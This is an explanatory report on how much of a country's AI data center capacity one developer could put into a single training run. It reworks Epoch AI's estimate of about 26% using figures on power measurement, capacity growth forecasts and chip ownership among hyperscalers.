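# How much of a country's AI data center capacity one developer could use for a single training run

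## What AI data center capacity is and how it is measured

AI data centers are buildings that house large numbers of specialised chips for developing and running artificial intelligence models. The industry usually states their size as electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A site's AI capacity is the power it can supply to its AI chips and the equipment around them. The largest models need a great deal of this power at one time, while cloud companies, their customers and their own products all compete for it. How much of a country's total could one developer put into a single training run? Three quantities, multiplied together, give the power:

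*power of one run = total AI capacity × one developer's share of it × the part of that share given to the run*

The run's share of the country's capacity is the product of the last two terms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI computing, multiplied them in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) and got about 26%. But calculating a developer's share requires a figure for the country's total capacity, and totals for the same date can differ by a factor of two because they count different things.

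### Training runs, experiments and inference

In a training run, a cluster of chips processes a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Ostrovsky (2026) puts a recent frontier run at around 10^26 calculations in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The chips have to exchange results frequently, so the run occupies the whole cluster for weeks or months. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days.

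The final training run is the one that directly produces a released model. Before it, developers run experiments, which include trials, failed attempts and models that are never released. According to Ostrovsky, developers use many times as much computing on these experiments as on the final run. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do work. It does not need one big linked cluster, since each request can go to any site with spare capacity.

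Developers can use the same chips for training, experiments or inference, so the share one run could take depends partly on what other work a developer is willing to stop during the run. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each of these uses took roughly a third of AI power.

### What a gigawatt figure counts

Rated capacity is the most power a data center can draw. Average consumption is its mean draw over a year, including idle time and maintenance. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that all US data centers, not only those used for AI, consumed a little over 20 GW on average. Data centers typically use about 40% to 60% of their rated capacity, so the total rated capacity was between 33 and 50 GW. Epoch AI puts the share higher for AI data centers, at 60% to 80%. Rated capacity is the right comparison for a training run, which needs all its chips powered at once.

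The figure also depends on whether it measures IT power or facility power. IT power covers only the computing equipment, such as chips, servers and networking. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI's 2024 study used a PUE of 1.2 for AI data centers and 1.5 for other data centers. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, cites Google's reported average of 1.1 for its own data centers.

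Some capacity totals count only the chips' power. Manufacturers rate each chip by its thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period. The power totals in Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* are sums of these ratings, and Epoch AI warns that a whole data center draws about twice as much.

OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which measures both OpenAI's fleet and the world total in computing speed. Dividing published power figures gives a higher share, 19%. OpenAI has put its own fleet at 1.9 GW for that date, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of over 10 GW. (An H100 equivalent, or H100e, is the computing speed of one H100 chip, measured in operations per second.) The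 10 GW is almost certainly a sum of chip ratings, since 15 million H100s at 700 W each make 10.5 GW, whereas OpenAI's 1.9 GW includes at least the servers and networks around its chips.

Timing causes a similar problem, because a chip maker books a sale around the time of delivery, and the chip may then spend weeks or months in storage, in transit or in a half-finished hall. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year. Many of Nvidia's GB200 servers reportedly stalled for months in early 2025 because the racks overheated.

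Contracted capacity is further from operation, and announced capacity is further still. EPRI's 2025 list of large projects includes Amazon's Indiana campus for the developer Anthropic, with 450 MW in its first phase and 2.2 GW eventually, but gives no date for the full size. The same list marks a 5 GW campus that Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed for 2030 as possibly cancelled. Plans like these belong in a forecast, because counting them in today's total would make every developer's share look smaller than it is.

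### From chips to watts and back

Some evidence on AI capacity is given in chips and some in watts, so comparing them requires an estimate of watts per chip. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate started from the H100's rating of 700 W. Epoch AI multiplied this by 1.96 to include processors, networking and other server equipment, a ratio it took from Nvidia's reference design (1.4 MW for 1,016 chips). It then multiplied by 1.2 for cooling and losses in the building, which gave 1,646 W per chip, rounded to 1,700 W. At that rate, the Llama run needed 27 MW. As a rough check, the first phase of Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, had 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1,500 W each.

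Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 1.1 kW each. That is 600 W less than the previous figure, and the difference still needs to be explained.

Part of the fall in power per H100e since 2024 comes from comparing IT power with the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI was quoting IT power, as technology companies tend to. Multiplying by 1.2 to include the rest of the building gives about 1.3 kW per H100e for the fleet, so the like-for-like fall is about a fifth, not the third calculated from the raw figures.

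Better chips account for the rest. The H100 itself has not become more frugal, and Epoch AI's current IT figure for it, 1,453 W, is a little above the 1,372 W implied by the 2024 method. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that went on sale around the end of 2024, draws more power per chip but does far more work with it. Epoch AI's figures for IT power compare as follows (the last column is a simple division):

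| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 ("Hopper") | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 1,453 W |
| Nvidia GB200 ("Blackwell") | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 830 W |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 870 W | about 0.66 | about 1,330 W |
| Google TPUs, average of recent generations | n/a | n/a | about 990 W |

Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI bought Nvidia's chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells. That mix uses roughly 1,060 W per H100e. Applying the old figure of 1,700 W to the same 1.9 GW would give an estimate of 1.1 million H100e, which is too low by more than a third.

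The newer rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, so the rate could be anywhere from about 870 to 1,500 W per H100e. If OpenAI was in fact reporting facility power, its fleet is up to 30% smaller than the central estimate. A separate calculation based on spending gives the estimate some support. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent 1.64 million H100e at prevailing prices. The H100e is also based on peak performance. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and the ratio in real workloads can be higher or lower.

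### World totals

Epoch AI estimated that cumulative world sales of AI chips reached roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. Its January 2026 announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, gave a figure of more than 15 million. That count probably stopped at the third quarter, for which the later estimate is about 16 million.

The number of those chips running at the end of 2025 is less certain. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running; if it takes two, about 12 million were. The delay makes such a large difference because the stock tripled during 2025, and buyers received a fifth of the total in the last three months. Epoch AI considers a delay of half a quarter to two quarters plausible but says detailed evidence is lacking.

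At 1.1 kW each, 12 to 16 million H100e need 13 to 18 GW of IT power, or 16 to 21 GW with a fifth added for the building. This is rough, because the world's mix of chips differs from OpenAI's, but it fits earlier estimates. RAND, an American policy research institute, put world AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025. Epoch AI counted 4 million H100e in mid-2024, or about 6 GW at 1.5 kW each, which would have reached around 9 GW in 2025 if growth had followed the trend. EPRI and Epoch AI used 10 GW for the world and 5 GW for the United States as their 2025 baseline. The figures behind that 10 GW are based on different definitions of power, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

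Published figures for 2026 are vaguer. In July, Ostrovsky put the worldwide total at "tens of gigawatts", comparable to New York State's peak use, with a large share in the United States. He also estimates that AI data center power needs roughly double every year. At that rate, 16 to 21 GW of facility power at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 23 to 30 GW by the middle of 2026.

Epoch AI also estimates capacity site by site, using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. One tally gives 20.4 GW of facility power across 99 sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing across 86 sites. The trend-based range looks safer than the world total of 46 GW that comes from dividing 20.4 GW by 44%. The two lists of sites differ, and a site's stated capacity may include halls that are not yet running. A total of 46 GW would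 also mean that capacity had more than doubled in under a year.

### The US fraction

Estimating a country's capacity from the world total also requires the fraction of world capacity located in that country, which nobody has measured well for the United States. EPRI and Epoch AI had two main pieces of evidence for their August 2025 paper. A dataset of AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues compiled for Epoch AI put 75% of computing performance in the United States. It includes only large, publicly known clusters and covers China especially poorly, so it probably overstates the American share. The International Energy Agency put 45% of the world's data center electricity use in the United States, but that figure includes every kind of data center, and AI is more concentrated in the United States than web hosting is. The paper's forecasts assume 50%, which is near the low end of this evidence,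 and the true figure is more likely to be higher than lower.

Chip ownership only partly shows how much capacity each country has. Chinese companies held roughly 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report relayed by Chip Briefing's newsletter, *Weekly*. That is about 6% of all chips sold, but the figure does not show where the other chips are. American companies also build abroad. OpenAI, for example, has announced a 1 GW site in the United Arab Emirates, with the first 200 MW due in 2026.

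The estimate of US capacity depends heavily on the assumed US share of the world's 13 to 18 GW of IT power. A share of one half gives 7 to 9 GW, and three quarters gives 10 to 13 GW. A training run that drew 1 GW of IT power at the end of 2025 would have used 15% of US capacity at the lowest of these estimates and 8% at the highest.

A developer's share of world capacity turns into a national share in this way:

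*share of US capacity = share of world capacity × (fraction of the developer's chips in the US ÷ fraction of the world's chips in the US)*

If a developer holds 12% of the world's capacity and keeps all of it in the United States, it has 16% of American capacity when the country holds 75% of the world total, and 24% when it holds 50%. The developer's share of American capacity equals its world share only if it spreads its chips across countries in the same proportion as everyone else. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate relied on this assumption because it applied the leading company's share of the world's chips to American power.

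## The 2024 estimate: one run could use about a quarter of US AI capacity

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It examined four possible obstacles: electrical power, chip supply, training data supply, and latency (the delay in passing results between chips). The 26% comes from the work on power, where Epoch AI estimated how much electricity one developer could gather for a single run by linking data centers in several parts of the United States.

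1. US data centers of all kinds have about 40 GW of rated capacity in 2024. The total grows by 15% a year and reaches about 90 GW in 2030.
2. Uses other than AI, such as internet services and ordinary cloud computing, take about 37 GW of the 40. They grow by 8% a year and take about 60 GW in 2030.
3. That leaves about 30 GW for AI in 2030, ten times the starting figure of 3 GW.
4. The company with the largest share holds about 33% of AI capacity.
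5. When that company starts a large run, it can have as much as 80% of its capacity on training.
6. One run can therefore use 33% × 80% = 26% of US AI capacity, or about 8 GW in 2030.

The 26% depends only on the company's share, which Epoch AI derived from estimates of chip stocks, and the fraction used for training, which it derived from a simple argument about the balance between training and inference. If the growth forecasts are wrong, the 26% would amount to more or less than 8 GW, but the percentage would not change.

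### How fast total capacity grows

Epoch AI took the 40 GW from the middle of its 33 to 50 GW range and checked it against data from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centers. With cooling and losses added, that data came to about 36 GW at the end of 2023 and a planned 48 GW at the end of 2024. An error in the starting total would change the estimate for AI by a smaller amount. Before rounding, six years of growth turn the 40 GW total into 93 GW and the 37 GW not used for AI into 59 GW, which leaves 34 GW for AI (30 GW with the rounder published numbers). Starting from a total of 33 GW would leave 29 GW, and starting from 50 GW would leave 41 GW.

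The growth rate matters far more, and the evidence for it was mixed. Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, was planning for data center power to grow 10% to 15% a year, after growth of 24% a year from 2017 to 2023. A smaller Virginia utility expected 17%. The capacity that SemiAnalysis tracks grew by about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and the projects planned for 2024 and 2025 would raise that to 32% if companies finished them on time. Epoch AI judged anything from 10% to 30% achievable and used 15% as its central figure. It called this arguably conservative because it relied on forecasts of expected growth to estimate how much growth was possible.

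One of the forecasts behind the 15% came from analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge*, Davenport, Singer and colleagues (2024) expected US data centers to use about 398 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, growing 15% a year from 2023. Their low case was 9% a year and their high case 20%. They also explained that when a utility is short of transmission lines, its forecast can be lower than demand because it partly reflects the lines the utility expects to build. In 2022, for example, Dominion temporarily stopped connecting new data centers in the busiest part of its territory because it did not have enough transmission lines to serve them.

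Other forecasters expected much more. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) of SemiAnalysis wrote that the IT capacity of US data centers would have to triple between 2023 and 2027, or grow by about 32% a year. The firm put North American capacity at roughly 25 GW of IT power at the end of 2023, so tripling would give about 74 GW, or close to 90 GW with a fifth added for the buildings' other power use. On that forecast, the US would reach Epoch AI's 2030 total in 2027. However, the forecast described the capacity that chip sales would require, and Patel and colleagues expected a power shortage to hinder that growth.

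The more recent evidence favours the faster forecasts. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, put new US data center capacity at 21 GW in 2026, rising to 84 GW by 2030. These appear to be annual additions, but even as a running total, 84 GW would exceed the 50 GW that Epoch AI allowed for 2024 to 2030. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to investors and the industry, and nobody outside the firm can check the model behind them. The paper also forecasts that the grid's spare capacity will run out by 2027, and that well over half of the new data centers from 2028 onwards will run on their own generators. Epoch AI deliberately left out that kind of expansion, assuming that power supply would not grow beyond what utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. By contrast, Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast for worldwide growth between 2023 and 2030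 only a little, from 160% to 175%.

### AI capacity as a remainder

Epoch AI forecast AI data center capacity by forecasting total data center capacity and subtracting its forecast for non-AI data centers. It started with data from SemiAnalysis, which counted about 2.5 GW of IT power in North American AI data centers at the end of 2023 and 22.1 GW in other data centers. Adding cooling and power losses, which are proportionally higher in non-AI data centers, brings these to 3 GW and 33 GW, so AI had about 8% of the total.

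The estimate of AI capacity is total data center capacity minus other uses, so it is very sensitive to both numbers. The 8% growth rate for other uses, which also came from SemiAnalysis, is at the low end of what Epoch AI found. Epoch AI's notes cite a Goldman Sachs projection that non-AI data centers' electricity use would grow from 165 TWh in 2024 to 304 TWh in 2030, or 10.7% a year. They also cite SemiAnalysis data on recent growth in non-AI capacity of 11% to 13%. At 10.7%, other uses take 68 GW in 2030 rather than 60 GW, which leaves 22 GW for AI and reduces the largest run from 8 GW to 6 GW.

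The table below repeats the calculation for several pairs of growth rates. The 9% and 20% growth rates for total capacity are the low and high cases from Davenport and colleagues. Every row starts with 40 GW of total capacity and 37 GW for other uses, covers six years, and gives one training run 26% of the capacity left after other uses. The first row is the published estimate, and the other rows keep its rounded figures of 90 GW and 60 GW where they apply.

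| Growth of total capacity | Growth of other uses | Total in 2030 | Other uses in 2030 | Left for AI | One run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8% | 90 GW | 60 GW | 30 GW | 8 GW |
| 15% | 10.7% | 90 GW | 68 GW | 22 GW | 6 GW |
| 20% | 8% | 119 GW | 60 GW | 59 GW | 15 GW |
| 20% | 10.7% | 119 GW | 68 GW | 51 GW | 13 GW |
| 9% | 8% | 67 GW | 60 GW | 7 GW | 2 GW |

Raising the growth of total capacity from 15% to 20% makes the total a third larger and doubles the capacity left for AI. Lowering it to 9% leaves AI with just over twice its starting capacity after six years. With the same assumptions about the developer, the size of the run changes in proportion to AI capacity, ranging from 2 GW to 15 GW.

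The published 30 GW also combines growth rates from forecasts that disagree. In the Goldman Sachs figures, other uses take 304 of the 398 TWh in 2030, which leaves 94 TWh, or 24%, for AI. That share of 90 GW is about 21 GW, close to the second row of the table. SemiAnalysis expected other uses to grow more slowly but the total to triple by 2027, which would leave AI with more than 40 GW of IT power that year. Epoch AI used the lower growth rate for both the total and other uses, and its 30 GW estimate falls between the two.

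Another reason to doubt the remainder is that the forecasts for other uses describe demand, which cloud companies don't have to meet before they serve AI. Epoch AI itself noted that providers could give AI capacity that the calculation had reserved for other work if AI proved more profitable or strategically more important.

The 30 GW estimate now looks too low. Going from 3 GW to 30 GW in six years means growing about 47% a year, which would have put US AI capacity at around 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. The estimates from chip sales put it at 7 to 13 GW of IT power by then, or 8 to 16 GW including the buildings' other power use. By August 2025, Epoch AI itself considered more than 50 GW plausible for 2030.

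### The two ranges

Epoch AI gave both results as 80% intervals, meaning it thought each true value had an 80% chance of falling within its range. It estimated that one run could use 16% to 40% of AI capacity, and that one run could draw 2 to 45 GW of power in 2030. The top of the range is 2.5 times the bottom for the share of capacity and more than 20 times the bottom for power.

The narrower range has a simple origin. Epoch AI thought the largest company's share was most likely 33% but could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and 80% of those two limits is 16% and 40%. The interval therefore includes no uncertainty about the 80% itself. If a company could give only half of its capacity to the run, the central figure would drop to 17% and the range to between 10% and 25%. (The summary of the study gives the range as "about 10% to 40%", but its notes and its derivation both have 16%.)

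The range in gigawatts comes from a model that repeatedly draws its inputs at random. For each input, such as the growth rate of US data center capacity, Epoch AI guessed a low, a middle and a high value and treated them as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It then fitted a metalog distribution, a flexible curve that can pass through any such set of points. The model keeps percentages between 0% and 100% and prevents capacity from shrinking. It also stops other uses from growing faster than total capacity, so AI's share of the total never falls below its starting level.

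Drawing every input independently would produce unlikely combinations, such as a boom in chip production with no boom in power. Epoch AI therefore linked some of the draws with a Gaussian copula, a method that makes high values of one input tend to come with high values of another without altering the range of either. It set the strength of each link as a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always move together. The growth of US data center capacity has a correlation of 0.5 with each of three inputs: the growth of chip production, the size of the largest single campus and the length of training runs. Its correlation with the bandwidth between data centers is 0.3. The reasoning for the link with the length of training runs is that developers who are short of power will train for longer.

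The list of correlations omits the growth of other uses and the largest company's share. Omitting the growth of other uses probably makes the range a little too wide. Davenport and colleagues had both AI and non-AI demand growing faster in their high case, and the capacity left for AI varies less when both rise together. In the table, the high case leaves 59 GW for AI if growth in other uses stays at 8%, but 51 GW if it speeds up too.

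Nearly all of the width of the 2 to 45 GW range comes from uncertainty about AI capacity, and very little from the developer's share. At the two ends of the growth range that Epoch AI thought achievable, 10% and 30% a year, total data center capacity in 2030 is 71 GW or 193 GW. Subtracting 60 GW for other uses leaves 11 GW or 133 GW for AI, so the growth rate alone produces a twelvefold difference. Uncertainty about the starting total and the growth of other uses widens it further. As a rough check, if the errors in the share and in AI capacity are independent and multiply, and both follow a lognormal distribution, AI capacity alone has to vary nearly twentyfold to produce the full range.

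### Chips in place of watts, and one training cluster

Epoch AI stated two of the estimate's assumptions in a note. It used each company's share of AI chips, measured by computing speed, in place of its share of power, because there was more data on chips and the two are strongly correlated. It also assumed that the shares in 2030 would be the same as in early 2024.

Substituting chip share for power share can shift the answer by several points, because chips differ in the power they need for the same speed. Epoch AI's best guess was that Google had the largest stock, mostly in its own TPU chips. If Google held 33% of all computing speed in TPUs at 990 W per H100e, and everyone else used H100s at 1,453 W (figures Epoch AI published later), Google would hold only 25% of the power. A run using 80% of that would take 20% of the country's capacity rather than 26%. The gap in early 2024 may have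 been smaller, since 990 W is an average for recent TPUs. The lower power share would not reduce Google's computing, so chip share is still the better guide to how large a model it could train, while power share is the better guide to how much of the country's electricity the run would need.

The other assumption is that a company puts most of its chips into a single training cluster, which it might reuse for inference afterwards. The 80% figure divides chips between training and inference, with no allowance for experiments or a second large run at the same time. A developer that used a third of its chips for experiments throughout the run could not reach 80%, even if it did no inference. Epoch AI acknowledged only the limit from inference, noting that some companies might reserve a substantial fraction of their chips to serve users.

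### A ceiling on feasible runs

Epoch AI compared the 8 GW limit with the power that the largest training run of 2030 would need if the trend in training continued. It expected that run to use about 2 × 10^29 calculations, some 5,000 times as many as the run for Llama 3.1 405B. Power would grow much less, because Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times the 27 MW of the Llama run, or roughly 6 GW.

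Epoch AI concluded that power would probably not stop the trend before 2030, because the 8 GW it estimated for one run exceeded the 6 GW the trend would require. This assumes developers could spread a run across several sites, since Epoch expected a single campus to supply 1 to 5 GW. The margin is thin and depends on growth rates. If other uses grow at 10.7% a year, the ceiling is about 6 GW, just enough for the trend. There is enough power for a run more than twice as large if total capacity grows at 20% a year.

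The 26% is the most that one developer could probably assemble, but the trend did not require that much, since a 6 GW run would use a fifth of the 30 GW. This share is not a physical limit. Epoch AI thought a developer could get significantly more power than its central estimate allowed if it paid for new power stations and planned three to five years ahead. It estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power the chips would cost around 40% as much as the chips themselves, which a company already buying the chips might well accept.

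Epoch AI estimated that the chips for a training run on the 2030 trend would cost around $200 billion, or about half that if the run lasted twice as long. It argued that investment on this scale was at least plausible if new models earned enough, but said that a thorough analysis of investment decisions was beyond the scope of the study.

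## Who owns AI capacity and who uses it

The 26% estimate assumes that one company holds about a third of all AI capacity. By the end of 2025, probably no developer had that much. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world's AI computing, but it rented a lot of this to other companies or used it for products such as search and advertising. OpenAI was probably the largest user, with about 11%.

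### Where the one third came from

Epoch AI got the 33% by estimating how many AI chips the best-supplied companies had at the start of 2024 and dividing the largest stock by the world total. It converted chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, whereas its later databases use 8-bit.

| Owner | H100e, start of 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 400,000 to 1.4 million | An analyst firm's estimate of TPU shipments |
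| Microsoft | 150,000 to 600,000 | An estimate of H100 purchases and a reported plan to triple its stock |
| Meta | 150,000 to 600,000 | An estimate of H100 purchases and Meta's own target for the end of 2024 |
| World | 1.5 to 3.5 million | Nvidia's revenue and chip prices, plus the TPU estimate |

Dividing the geometric mean of the Google range (about 750,000) by that of the world range (about 2.3 million) gives 33%, and ordinary midpoints give 36%. The possible range for Google's share is much wider. The world total included 500,000 to 1.6 million H100s and another 200,000 to 1 million H100e in Nvidia's older chips and other GPUs. Google's share was 13% if it had 400,000 H100e and everyone else had as many as possible, and 67% if it had 1.4 million and everyone else had as few as possible. Epoch AI's range of 20% to 50% leaves out both extremes.

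The result depended most on the evidence about Google, which was the weakest. Epoch AI relied on an estimate by the analyst firm TechInsights that 1.5 million TPUs shipped in 2022 and 2 million in 2023. Most were probably fifth-generation chips, which came in an efficient version and a much faster one. Nobody outside Google knew the proportions, so Epoch AI assumed the faster version made up anywhere from 10% to 90% of the total. It then added between 250,000 and 1.5 million previous-generation chips.

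It left out Google's Nvidia chips because Google had trained its flagship models only on TPUs. The 33% is therefore Google's TPUs as a share of all chips, and the share Google owned would have been somewhat higher. But Google may not have been the largest owner, since the tops of the ranges for Microsoft and Meta are above the bottom of Google's.

A later estimate suggests the original one was too high. Epoch AI now estimates that Google's TPUs totaled 916,000 H100e (between 678,000 and 1.25 million) at the end of 2024, which is within the range it originally gave for a year earlier. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the later one omits older chips (Epoch AI has tracked TPUs only from 2023). The switch to 8-bit arithmetic also halves the count for any chip that, unlike the H100, is no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit.

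### Owners at the end of 2025

Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first with about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 25% of the world total, including almost 4 million in TPUs.

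Meta had 2.3 million H100e, a little over a tenth of the world total, which leaves roughly a third for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. Outside the five, CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e (4%) and xAI, the developer that SpaceX has since bought, had about 550,000 (3%). The remaining owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, research laboratories and businesses that run their own chips.

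So the largest owner's share is closer to 25% than 33%. Assuming, as before, that a company can put 80% of its chips into training, a 25% share lowers the estimate from 26% to 20%.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Companies rarely reveal how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI starts with the sellers. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's total chip sales from its revenue and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much of this comes from each company, mostly for 2024. Epoch AI averaged their figures and adjusted them for 2025:

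| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7% to 8% |

Epoch AI based some of its adjustments on companies' capital spending. If Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That is implausible for a company that was rapidly building AI data centers, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue. Microsoft's spending was consistent with the analysts' figure, so Epoch AI left that figure unchanged.

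Oracle's share was harder to estimate because few analysts had covered the company. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's $72 billion in calendar 2025. Epoch AI gave Oracle a larger share than this ratio implied because Oracle leases its buildings and so puts nearly all of its investment into equipment.

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* is their discount, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is

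*(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)*

Companies that together make up half of the market and get a discount of 5% to 10% receive 3% to 6% more chips than an estimate based on their revenue share would give. Epoch AI then adds each company's own chips, assigning all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon.

CoreWeave's disclosures allow a partial check of Epoch AI's estimates. The company reported 850 MW of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 780,000 H100e in operation. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion during the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. This supports Epoch AI's conversion from power to chips, but it does not test its division of Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers, which still depends on analysts' estimates from 2024 and early 2025.

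The data also count chips sold, including those not yet installed. They do not record where the chips are, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so Google's share of American capacity could be higher or lower than 25%.

### Capacity in gigawatts

Hyperscalers sometimes disclose their power capacity, but the figures are hard to convert into AI capacity. Amazon reported adding 3.8 GW in the 12 months to September 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud business, AWS, had doubled its power capacity since 2022 and would double it again by 2027, according to Computer Weekly. He expected Amazon to add at least another gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025.

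These statements imply that AWS had at least 7.6 GW of capacity by autumn 2025, ignoring any sites it closed. If its capacity doubled after 2022, half of the total was added since then, and AWS added 3.8 GW in the last year alone. The total includes the ordinary cloud computing that AWS sells around the world. If it were all for AI, it would be a large part of world AI capacity.

In October 2026, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, as D'Innocenzio reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, which would need about 2 GW of IT power if all were Trainium2 chips, or 4.7 GW if all were Nvidia GB200s. The actual power need depends on the mix and on how much power Amazon's newer chips draw. Jassy said customers were taking up the new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed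 it.

CoreWeave's figures are more useful because nearly all of its capacity is for AI. Its total capacity grew from 420 MW in March 2025 to 850 MW in December, and the company expected to reach about 1.7 GW by the end of 2026.

### How a hyperscaler divides its chips

A hyperscaler can rent its AI chips to cloud customers, use them for its own products, or give them to its own AI laboratory. Epoch AI does not know which use is largest across the industry. The laboratory cannot simply take chips from the other two uses, because cloud customers often have contracts lasting several years and moving chips away from a profitable product has an immediate cost. Managers have to weigh that cost against the value of a model that may not earn anything for some time.

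Google is the best-documented case. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of its machine-learning computing would go to Google Cloud in 2025, and slightly more than half in 2026. It is unclear whether she was measuring computing by power, money or speed. Google Cloud's customers include Anthropic and businesses that use Gemini, Google's own family of models. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, therefore accounts for part of the cloud half as well as part of the internal half.

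Epoch AI estimated DeepMind's use, which includes running its models for customers, in four steps:

1. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, after allowing for chips it had bought but not yet installed.
2. About 35% of the cloud half was for DeepMind's models. Business use of Gemini probably needed less than 1 million H100e, because Google had a smaller part of that market than Anthropic or OpenAI.
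3. About 57% of the internal half was for DeepMind, including its research and consumer products such as the Gemini chatbot.
4. The total is 50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46% of Google's chips, or about 1.6 million H100e.

Steps 2 and 3 are largely guesses, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind's share of Google's chips is 32% to 67%. Some evidence supports these guesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mainly covers shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. DeepMind also pays less for computing because it uses Google's own chips.

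SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's capacity, which is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's figure. If both figures were right, training would take 80% of the half Google uses internally, and consumer use of Gemini could take most of the rest, leaving very little for Google's other AI products.

Epoch AI's percentages also give a rough maximum for DeepMind. If Google stopped all its other internal AI work but kept its commitments to outside cloud customers, DeepMind's models could use the whole internal half and 35% of the cloud half. That is about 2.3 million H100e, or 14% of the 16 million running worldwide. Google's advertising and search would lose the AI systems they depend on, so Google is unlikely to go nearly this far for a training run.

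Meta has no cloud division, so it mainly has to decide how to divide computing capacity between its laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its recommender systems. The recommender systems choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. They support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year, and Meta credits them with much of the increase in time people spend on Facebook and watching Instagram videos.

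In early 2025 Meta expected most of that year's investment to go to its core business, including recommenders. This is weak evidence of how Meta divided its AI chips, because core investment also includes non-AI equipment. Suppose 70% of Meta's investment was for AI, and 51% of the total went to the core business. If all of the other 30% counted as core, recommenders would account for only 21% of the total, or less than a third of the AI spending.

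Analysts thought in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta then hired many leading researchers for its new laboratory, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the capacity Meta added in 2025 to the laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory had 52% of Meta's working chips at the end of the year, with an interval of 33% to 81%. Meta also began signing contracts to rent chips from other companies, so it could expand the laboratory without taking as many chips from recommenders.

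Microsoft buys more of Nvidia's chips than any other hyperscaler, but there is no comparable estimate of how it divides them among renting computing to OpenAI, running OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and developing its own models. Epoch AI considers Microsoft's model development less mature than Google's or Meta's, but does not know how much computing that work uses.

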